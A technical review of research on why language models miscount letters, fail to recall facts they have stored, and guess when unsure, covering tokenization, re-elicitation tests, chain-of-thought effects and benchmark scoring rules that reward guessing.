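This only works if the model can spell. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested models on single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of them correctly, while Amber, a model of similar size, spelled 58.9%. Their probes could often identify a token's first letter from the numbers that represent the token at the model's input, but were much less accurate on later letters. The model appears to work out the rest in later layers as it spells. Its training presumably included fewer examples of spelling tokens cut from random runs of a's and b's, which may be why reasoning alone did not help on Zhang and colleagues' plain strings.

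The size of the effect varies between models. With a chain of thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the a's correctly in 50.6% of the longest plain strings, compared with 2.0% for GPT-4o mini. Separating the letters with commas and spaces raised Claude's accuracy to 91.4%. Adding quotation marks as well lowered it slightly, to 87.3%, possibly because the chain of thought became too long.

Punctuation is also an imperfect way to test the tokenizer because it makes the string longer and less like ordinary text. Overriding the tokenizer avoids this. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) did so with Llama 3.1 and found improvements of up to 14% on tasks such as manipulating strings or understanding code. Even a clean test of single-letter tokens can therefore give different results for different tasks.

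### Counting a letter and finding its position

The task matters because different questions require different information about a token. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. Seven models were given two counting tasks and two tasks about position, and could answer only with a number. The table shows the average accuracy and how strongly two token features correlated with correct answers. A negative correlation means the models did worse as the feature increased.

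| Task | Accuracy | Number of tokens in the string | Length of the token containing the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | −0.05 | not measured |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | −0.14 | not measured |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | −0.04 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens hardly mattered for counting a given letter. The true count mattered more, with a correlation of −0.31, which agrees with the earlier finding about repeated letters. The length of the token containing the letter was a better predictor for finding a position. In GPT-4o, the study's most accurate model, it was the strongest of the six features Uzan and Pinter examined, with a correlation of about −0.25 for both position tasks.

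A plausible explanation is that counting a letter requires only its total in each token, while finding its position also requires the order of the letters inside the token. The longer the token, the more of that order the model has to work out. But a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether an answer is right. Longer tokens also tend to come from longer words, which are harder anyway.

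The models could not write out any steps on CharBench, so it has the same limit as the study by Fu and colleagues. The weak link between the number of tokens and counting errors is good evidence against the idea that models miscount because a word is split into too many pieces. It does not rule out that they miscount because the letters inside those pieces are hard to access.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for word length by pairing English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenizers cut the random strings into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for English. Most of the 197 comparisons showed no clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. This fits the view that long tokens hide letters. If models simply struggled with unfamiliar text, the random strings should have been harder.

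In the same paper, when models had to give the length of an English word without thinking first, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are usually much longer, so the extra letters could explain some or all of the drop.

### Giving models the spelling

A more direct test is to keep the tokens and add information about their spelling. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order. In one model of each pair, the numbers that represented a token at the input also encoded its characters and their positions. The largest models had roughly 800 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

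In the largest pair, adding spelling information raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Nothing else differed between the two models, so the lack of spelling information must have caused some of the ordinary model's errors. It did not cause all of them, because the improved model still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong. Neither model reversed any words correctly, and both usually wrote them forwards.

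Some researchers have removed the tokenizer and built models that read bytes, which in English text are single characters. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting an existing model, Olmo 3 7B, to read bytes. The model's score on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, rose from 56.9 to 78.6, though the change of input may not account for the whole gain.

However, the developers also trained the original token-based model further on the same new data, and its score rose to 72.9. About 0.04% of that data was exercises about letters, none of which used words from the test. About 16 of the 22 points came from the additional training and only about 6 from the switch to bytes. A comparison of only the original model and the final byte-based one would have led developers to blame the tokenizer for a problem that was mostly a lack of suitable training.

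Models that read single characters also struggle to manipulate them. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-based model spelled 97.3% of words correctly, compared with 91.5% for a token-based model. But the byte model correctly inserted a letter into a word only 7.8% of the time, and the token model 9.6%. Both swapped letters correctly less than 2% of the time.

Replacing the tokenizer to fix letter counting also adds a lot of computation if the new model processes every byte separately, because text contains many more bytes than tokens. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found that a byte model did significantly better than a token model on CUTE, but neither was clearly better on general benchmarks.

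### What the available fixes do

Using a larger model often helps. In Larni and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave the correct word length 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time. But all eight models tested, none with more than 32 billion parameters, did very poorly on some tasks. One task was to return the characters between two numbered positions in a text of a few hundred words. The best model got 6.75% of these right, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen models both got 0.5%.

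Rewording the question is less dependable. Xu and Ma tried six wordings of the letter-counting question, and Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 55.4%. A detailed prompt written with Claude's help gave the lowest accuracy, although a similar prompt gave Llama 3 its best result on word length.

A developer can train a model on the questions it gets wrong, but the improvement may be narrow. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on 10,000 letter-counting examples, and its accuracy at letter counting rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and its accuracy at giving a word's length fell from 74.6% to 64.4%. The Bolmo developers got a broader improvement by mixing varied letter exercises into a much larger body of training text.

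The narrowest version of this fix would be to train a model on "strawberry" itself. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could finally answer how many r's are in the word. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s ...’* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. Another user's ChatGPT had counted just one.

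Rabe and colleagues had seen the same pattern in November 2025, when ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini made mistakes after slight changes to the question. An earlier thread on Google's developer forum, *How many rs in strawberrry*, reports that none of four Gemini 2.0 models found all four r's in that misspelling.

A model that gets "strawberry" right but a similar word wrong has probably memorised the answer. TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded a solution, and Rabe and colleagues collected replies that they regard as signs of explicit training. It is hard to be sure, because so many people have discussed "strawberry" online that a model could have learned the answer in pretraining. Either way, a right answer to this question no longer shows that the model can count letters.

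Most of the reported failures on altered words come from single attempts, and people are more likely to post a failure than a success. These reports show that the problem outlasted the fix for "strawberry" but not how often it occurs. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) still listed the n's in the days of the week among the things ChatGPT miscounted. Companies have released stronger models since then. A fair test of a stronger model would use many altered or invented words, ask about each several times, and compare direct answers with answers that write out the steps.

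Spacing out the letters takes little effort, but it works best with a chain of thought, and accuracy depends on the separator. When Zhang and colleagues put spaces between the letters, GPT-4o mini with a chain of thought counted 10.9% of the longest strings correctly. Commas and spaces raised this to 28.1%, and quotation marks around each letter raised it to 56.1%. A space or comma often merges with the letter beside it to form a new token, so letters the user has separated may not be separate tokens.

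Writing out steps helps with practical tasks as well as trick questions. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on tasks that depend on individual characters, such as masking digits in card numbers and reading maps made of text symbols. When asked to find diagonal lines of five stones on a board drawn in text, DeepSeek-V3 was right 30% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 81%. R1 often broke the tokens into characters as it reasoned.

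These gains can require many more tokens. On the board tasks, R1 used about 13,800 tokens per question, six times as many as V3. OpenAI's o4-mini got 97% of the diagonal questions right on its high reasoning setting and 42% on its low one. A user who turns reasoning down to save money may therefore see errors that the same model can avoid at a higher setting.

Small models often gain nothing from longer reasoning. Hou and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason did worse on most of their tasks than a similar model without that training. Reasoning can also make a capable model worse on a task it already does well. Larni and colleagues tested whether models can recognize palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without thinking and 88.6% with it. With no examples, thinking raised its score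 from 91.9% to 95.5%.

Running code is the most dependable fix for exact counts, because the model no longer needs to know what its tokens contain or keep a tally. The command `"strawberry".count("r")`, for example, works on the characters themselves. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in programming also failed counting tasks when they answered directly, but the Python programs these models wrote on request solved the tasks perfectly.

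Even when a program counts the letters, the model still has to copy the word correctly. In the forum thread about "strawberrry", one Gemini model repeated the word in its normal spelling and reported three r's. A program given that corrected spelling would also return three. For misspelled words, product codes and other unusual strings, the program should take the user's original text, not the model's copy.

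## Missing facts and facts the model fails to recall

A model can count the letters in a word from the word alone, but it needs to know a fact to give someone's birth year. If the prompt does not supply the year, a wrong answer does not show whether the model lacks the fact or has it but failed to recall it when asked that particular question.

Researchers distinguish missing facts from failed recall by the model's behaviour. They call a fact missing if the model does not produce it under any condition they test. Recall has failed if the model answers a question wrongly but gets it right when the wording, setting or language changes without adding information. A judgement that a fact is missing is always provisional, because another wording might elicit it.

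### Errors on questions the model can answer

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) first identified which facts a model could produce reliably. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none was, and they set aside the rest.

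They then put the known questions into four altered prompts. The mildest asked for entirely factual and precise answers. Another was written as if by an invented person who wanted help with very hard questions. A third contained typos and described a weak student who needed only half marks. The last began with three questions with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

The models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, and the false answers caused the most errors. Even the request for accuracy led to errors on 4% to 12% of them. Llama 3.1 had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt included that request.

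The researchers took 500 errors of each kind and added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of those where the fact was missing. A developer might therefore dismiss the instruction as useless after trying it only on obscure questions, or assume it works on all errors after trying it only on familiar ones.

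Part of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the errors. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times under a plain prompt and wrongly under one altered prompt, so almost any further change might restore some right answers. Other wordings of the instruction worked just as well, and a very similar request had originally caused errors. The study shows that the two groups of errors respond differently, but it is weak evidence that asking for accuracy itself helps.

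The results also apply only to the model that produced them, so anyone who switches to another model needs to repeat the diagnosis. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' knowledge as the number of facts both knew divided by the number either knew. The overlap was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. For errors on facts that both models knew, the overlap was only 0.1 to 0.36.

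### The re-elicitation test

Simhi and colleagues' method doesn't classify questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published a test that also covers these questions, along with evidence that few researchers had been checking for failed recall.

They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident error. By the audit's own table, 48 papers concluded that their errors needed new knowledge, at least in part, and 41 of those had not tested whether the errors survived a change of wording. (The question may not have applied to all 41.)

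The team also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Nineteen said that one of the most important distinctions is whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

In the re-elicitation test, researchers ask a model the same question in several equivalent ways to see whether any of them produces the right answer. Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five sampling settings, and checked that the paraphrases gave no hints. They then gave one of three labels to each question the model had answered wrongly in its original wording. One label, "semantic illusion", is a term from psychology. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's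 ark.

| Replies across all versions of the question | Label in the study | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | Semantic illusion | Failed recall |
| None is right and none expresses doubt | Confabulation | Missing fact, answered with a confabulation |
| None is right and at least one expresses doubt | Expressed uncertainty | Missing fact, with abstention or open doubt |

The researchers applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors counted as failed recall, 36% as confabulation and 2% as open uncertainty. These shares come from questions assembled for the study, so they don't measure how often each kind of error occurs in ordinary use.

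When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and open uncertainty rose to 32%. However, a single hesitant reply is enough to change the label, and the result does not show that the models would have expressed doubt when asked the original question. Why models guess when they could abstain is a separate problem.

About ten paraphrases are usually enough. Labels based on ten scored about 0.8 for agreement with labels based on all 30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Under different sampling settings, the labels agreed 85% of the time, even though Llama repeated its exact words only 34% of the time.

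Adding paraphrases can change a question's classification from missing fact to failed recall, but never the reverse. The test's count of missing facts is therefore an upper limit. Its count of recall failures gives no such limit, because the test counts a lucky guess as a recovered fact.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model lacks a fact but has a chance $p$ of guessing it on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. When $p$ is 5%, this is 40% for 10 tries and 79% for 30. A test that asks for each fact in 30 paraphrases, and treats one right answer as proof that the model knows it, would therefore misclassify most such facts as failed recall.

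Real tries are not independent, since a model may repeat the same wrong guess every time. The chance of guessing right on each try also depends on the question. It is small for a birth year, about one in twelve for a birth month, and one in two for a yes-or-no question, which makes the test worthless for yes-or-no questions.

Kim and colleagues found that their paraphrases did not, on average, make the right answer more probable. This is good evidence that the paraphrases did not hint at the answer, but it does not rule out lucky guesses. For the median question they labelled as failed recall, Gemma gave the right answer to 17% of the paraphrases and Llama to 13%, or about five and four out of 30. Guessing with a 5% chance of being right would average 1.5 out of 30, so both models did better than that on the typical question. But half of the questions were at or below the median, and the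 right answers to some of those may have been lucky guesses.

A stricter rule reduces the problem. The table shows how often a model that only guesses would pass under each of several rules, assuming its tries are independent.

| Rule for counting a fact as known | 5% chance per guess | 25% chance per guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 right | 40% | 94% |
| At least 1 of 30 right | 79% | Over 99.9% |
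| At least 4 of 30 right | 6% | 96% |
| More than half of 8 right | Under 0.01% | 3% |
| All 6 right | Under 0.01% | 0.02% |

The strict rules miss facts that the model can produce only occasionally. The right threshold depends on how often the model guesses correctly. To measure this, an investigator can ask the same kinds of questions about invented people, choose plausible answers in advance and count how often the model's replies match. Any matches must be luck, so the model should produce a real fact clearly more often than that before it counts as failed recall.

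### How 14 methods did on each kind of error

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-score 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some of the methods compare several sampled answers and treat disagreement as a warning. Others use the model's internal signals, and three bring in outside knowledge. The table shows average results for the seven detection methods that estimate uncertainty and for the correction methods that do the same. The last two columns use the labels assigned when the test's prompts invited the model to say "I don't know".

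| Type of error | Missed | Corrected after detection | Missed, with invitation | Corrected, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed recall | 35.6% | 29.5% | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 3.9% | 50.4% | 2.2% |
| Open uncertainty | 22.9% | 0.0% | 30.8% | 0.4% |

The methods saw only the original question. With the invitation to express doubt, an error counted as a confabulation only if the model never expressed doubt, even when invited to. The detectors missed half of these. Miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points, so small differences in those columns mean little. Correction rates differ much more clearly, at about 30% for failed recall and 2% to 4% for confabulation.

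Only the methods that used outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. Even these methods did better on failed recall, perhaps because the material they added often lacked the missing fact. They also flagged all three kinds of error at similar rates, so they would look up facts the model could have recalled without help.

The best warning sign also depended on the type of error. Methods that looked for doubt in the model's wording were best at catching openly uncertain answers and worst at catching confabulations, which contain no such wording. Among the uncertainty signals, those from inside the model worked best for confabulations. A single hallucination score can hide these differences, because a detector may score well mainly by flagging answers that already express uncertainty.

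One could object that these results are circular. The researchers define a confabulation as an error that persists through every rewording, so rewording fails to correct it by definition. They reply that they used those paraphrases only to label the questions and never gave them to the methods. The difference in correction also appeared with methods that do not use paraphrases, such as those that change how the model chooses tokens.

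This answers the simplest form of the objection. But a question counts as failed recall only if some small change has already produced the right answer, and other small changes are then likely to work too. The labels therefore help predict which errors a simple fix will correct, but they cannot prove that the model lacks the facts needed for the other questions.

### Storage and recall in stronger models

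To find out whether a model has stored a fact it does not produce, researchers can recreate the setting in which the model probably learned it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting more than four million answers from 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words long. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model got more than half of its eight answers right on either task.

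To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four short questions, two direct and two reverse. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question was where Oasis first played, and a reverse question was which band played its first gig there. The model had to answer all four questions correctly more than half of the time.

The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without a chain of thought, and 11% to 12% even with one. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures became more common as storage improved, peaking at 40% without a chain of thought.

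In this study, Gemini 3 Pro's gap between obscure and popular subjects was much larger in recalling facts than in storing them, although errors about obscure subjects are usually attributed to facts the model never learned. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Without a chain of thought, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited.

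The recall test is stricter than most users need because it requires right answers to both direct and reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. The storage test is lenient because the passage contains clues that a short question lacks. The researchers excluded facts that were easy to guess and did not allow a chain of thought, but the model may still have inferred some right answers. A better-worded question therefore won't always elicit a fact counted as stored.

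Wikipedia is also a favourable case, because developers are likely to prioritise it in training. The 95% to 98% figure would not apply to a company's internal documents, or to Varnholt if her birth appears only in a parish register.

Calderon and colleagues also compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. Individual answers can still change from one paraphrase to another, as they did for Kim and colleagues, if the gains and losses cancel out. But the result limits what rewording can do as a fix, because a user who doesn't have the investigator's answer key cannot tell which reply to trust.

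### Why a chain of thought helps recall

Writing out a chain of thought was a more dependable fix. In the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points for facts from the least-visited pages and 11.3 points for those from the most-visited. The models' right answers also became more consistent, which suggests that the improvement did not come from more varied guesses.

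The reason this works is less obvious, since recalling where a band first played takes no deduction. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first was that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced the model's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no chain of thought, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected part of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

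Filler never helped as much as a real chain of thought, so the content had to matter too. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had written down and removed any that gave away the model's answer or the correct one. Giving the model this short list with the chain of thought turned off produced most of the benefit. Writing down related facts apparently helps the model recall the one it needs.

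The related facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a search-enabled model and found that chains of thought with invented facts were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Recalling where Varnholt studied may help a model recall her birth year, but if it invents the date of her doctorate, it may give a birth year that fits that date.

Models may not make full use of this ability without prompting. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concludes that, by default, the models do not recall facts as well as they could, and that rewarding right answers through reinforcement learning can improve their recall. Such training would suit failed recall because it teaches the model to use facts it already has.

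### Recognition without recall

A model may recognize the right answer in a list even though it cannot recall that answer without the list. Calderon and colleagues found that when models had to produce the answer themselves, reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The models had evidently learned the connection in both directions, but could not always use it to recall the answer.

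Recognizing an answer is weaker evidence that a model knows a fact than recalling it, because the options supply information and a guess may succeed. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, correctly answered 37.8% of multiple-choice questions when it had failed the matching fill-in questions.

The first figure, 37.8%, may include many guesses. With four options, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. If each result depended on a single choice, the share the model actually recognised would be about $(0.378 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25)$, or 17%. The researchers moved the right answer through four positions, and if the model had to choose it every time, guessing would add almost nothing. The paper does not state which rule they used, so the result shows that the model can recognise some facts it fails to recall, but the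 share remains uncertain.

Comparing the two abilities can also help explain damage from further training. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose TriviaQA score fell from 65.03% to 43.95% after training on a specialised subject, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. The stable scores suggest that the model had mainly become worse at producing answers, but those benchmarks cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison is not conclusive. A developer who saw only the TriviaQA score might conclude that training had erased the facts and pay to teach them again.

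The beginning of the answer is a smaller cue than a full list of options. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Starting with a random token lowered accuracy.

The first token can give away a good part of the answer, so the researchers added a control. They compared the correct beginning with a wrong one that fitted the same type of answer and that the model had given the same probability. The models continued the correct beginning with more confidence. This is evidence against lucky guessing, because a model that had not learned the fact should not favour either beginning.

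Users still can't rely on the cue as a fix, because they would need to know the answer to choose it. When Sok and colleagues had the models search through possible first characters without the answer, accuracy improved little, because the models tended to select their own wrong beginnings. However, writing out a chain of thought, which doesn't require knowing the answer, also corrected most of the errors that the cue corrected.

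### Facts available in one language only

Translating a question adds no information, so asking it in another language can also serve as a re-elicitation test. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, largely from exams and professional tests in 86 countries, and paired each question with an English translation.

Some questions concern universal facts, such as the laws of physics. Others concern local facts found mainly in local-language sources, such as the names of traditional instruments. The table shows the accuracy of four commercial models on both. The last column shows how much more the original language helped with local facts than with universal ones.

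| Model | Universal facts, original / English | Local facts, original / English | Extra benefit for local facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% / 75.5% | 75.2% / 63.3% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% / 76.0% | 72.5% / 63.4% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% / 76.0% | 67.0% / 60.8% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% / 73.2% | 62.5% / 55.7% | 7.9 points |

All four models did better on local facts in the original language. Poor translation probably explains part of this, since Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 5.6 points in English even on universal facts. The extra benefit in the last column is better evidence that models recall some local facts more easily in the language in which they learned them. But translation may also harm questions about local customs more than questions about physics.

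Most open models showed the opposite pattern. On questions about particular regions, 18 of the 20 did better in English, by up to 11 points. Romanou and colleagues compared how often models were right only in English on regional questions and on universal ones, and the two rates differed by at most 5.8 points. Much of the trouble therefore seems to be that models don't understand the original language well enough, so translating the question into English may help more than supplying another document about the region.

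A single pair of answers is poor evidence for either pattern. A model that guesses randomly and independently among four options in each language will be right in exactly one language 37.5% of the time ($2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$). To diagnose one fact, an investigator should ask for it several times in each language, without answer options.

Models seem to lack some facts in both languages. On 13.6% of the regional questions, the 23 models in this analysis, taken as a group, did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, so the keys need checking first. If the keys are right, rewording or translating these questions is unlikely to help, and the model needs to be given a source. Although models store nearly all Wikipedia facts, they do not store all the knowledge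 people want from them.

### Choosing a fix

The table shows what different test results support. A correct answer should count only if it occurs more often than guessing would explain.

| Test result | Fixes it supports | Fixes it gives no reason to try |
|---|---|---|
| Right under other wordings or with a chain of thought | Use a chain of thought, or train the model to recall facts it has | Repeat the same text about the fact in training |
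| Right in one language only | Ask in that language and translate the reply | Assume that the model lacks the fact |
| Wrong in open questions, but right among options | Offer candidate answers from a reliable list, or train for recall | Treat recognition as proof that rewording will work |
| Wrong in every test | Supply a source, train on the fact, or have the model abstain | Reword the question, lower the temperature or ask for accuracy |

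More fixes can work for failed recall than for a missing fact. Retrieval can correct both problems and may be the safest choice when errors have serious consequences, though it adds a search that may be unnecessary if the model already knows the fact. More training text can also help with failed recall if it presents the fact in new ways, as Allen-Zhu and Li's reworded biographies did.

The improvement in storage across the Gemma 3 family suggests that using a larger model may help with a missing fact. It can help only if the fact was in that model's training text.

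Jiang and colleagues tested whether diagnosing a model's failures helps in choosing its training. Over several rounds, they trained Qwen3-4B on a company's safety and compliance rules. In each round they estimated whether the model mainly lacked facts, could not recall them or could not apply them, and chose the training accordingly. The model scored 58.92 with this method, 53.75 when they chose the training only by which topics it got wrong, and 50.50 when they used all the training material at once.

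Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, used a similar approach with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on material from retrieved passages when a fact seemed to be missing, and used clearer questions, broken into parts, when its answers were unstable. This worked better than ordinary training on the same kind of questions, though the improvement may have come as much from the better material as from separating the two cases.

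A diagnosis can also go out of date. When Jiang and colleagues diagnosed their model only once and reused the result in every round, its score fell to 39.00, below the 53.75 it reached with no such diagnosis. Among items where the model still failed to apply the facts after the first round, its pattern of recognition and recall had changed in 57.1%. The share of these items for which it could recall all the tested facts rose from 12.2% before that round to 40.9% after it. The model still answered these items incorrectly, but more training on the facts was no longer the right fix for many of them.

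## Why models guess when they do not know, and what reduces it

A model that never learned Ilse Varnholt's birth year has no reliable way to give the right one, but that does not explain why it writes "1878" instead of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, argue that pretraining produces guesses and that the way people grade models then rewards them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument and adds an experiment.

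### How pretraining leads to false statements

Pretraining pushes a model to give each piece of text roughly the probability with which it occurs. Kalai and colleagues link this to a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. In this task, half the statements come from error-free text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can sort them by counting a statement as valid when it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that $\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - |V|/|E| - \delta$. Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the mixture it sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The calibration error, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives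 to statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the error-free text.

The factor of two arises from both kinds of sorting error. Each falsehood wrongly accepted above the cut-off makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the mixture, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The other error is rejecting valid statements below the cut-off. Suppose these make up 10% of the error-free text, and so 5% of the mixture. A calibrated model gives a total probability of 10% to everything below the cut-off. No single statement there has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the valid ones together have a probability of at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest of the 10% goes to falsehoods.

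For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A name also gives no clue to a birthday, so a model that never saw the date cannot identify it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once indicates how much has not yet occurred. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect a model just out of pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which the training text mentions many times.

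The theorem behind this estimate subtracts a few correction terms, one of which is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. That term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the result is informative only for large training sets. The result is also an average, so an investigator cannot use it to determine whether the model has learned Varnholt's date from the one obituary that printed it.

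The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since it applies only to models that stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Training after pretraining could move a language model closer to this behavior, and the second part of their account is about why it hasn't fully done so.

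### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score an abstention below an answer that contains factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, which would favour models that guess.

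Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The table's last column adds the score each model would get per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

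o4-mini looks better on accuracy alone, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When prompted to always guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower because it abstained, and a developer who blamed a lack of knowledge would have trained the model to fix the wrong problem.

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing when a model is unsure. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$ if it answers, which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To set this threshold at a confidence of $t$, the grader uses a penalty of $L = t/(1-t)$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.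 (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and 0.9 needs 9.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back when mistakes have serious consequences. They tested how the rule changes the effect of a simple safeguard, in which each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered the scores of all four models, including Gemini 3 Pro's from 71% to 61% and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised all four scores, including Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

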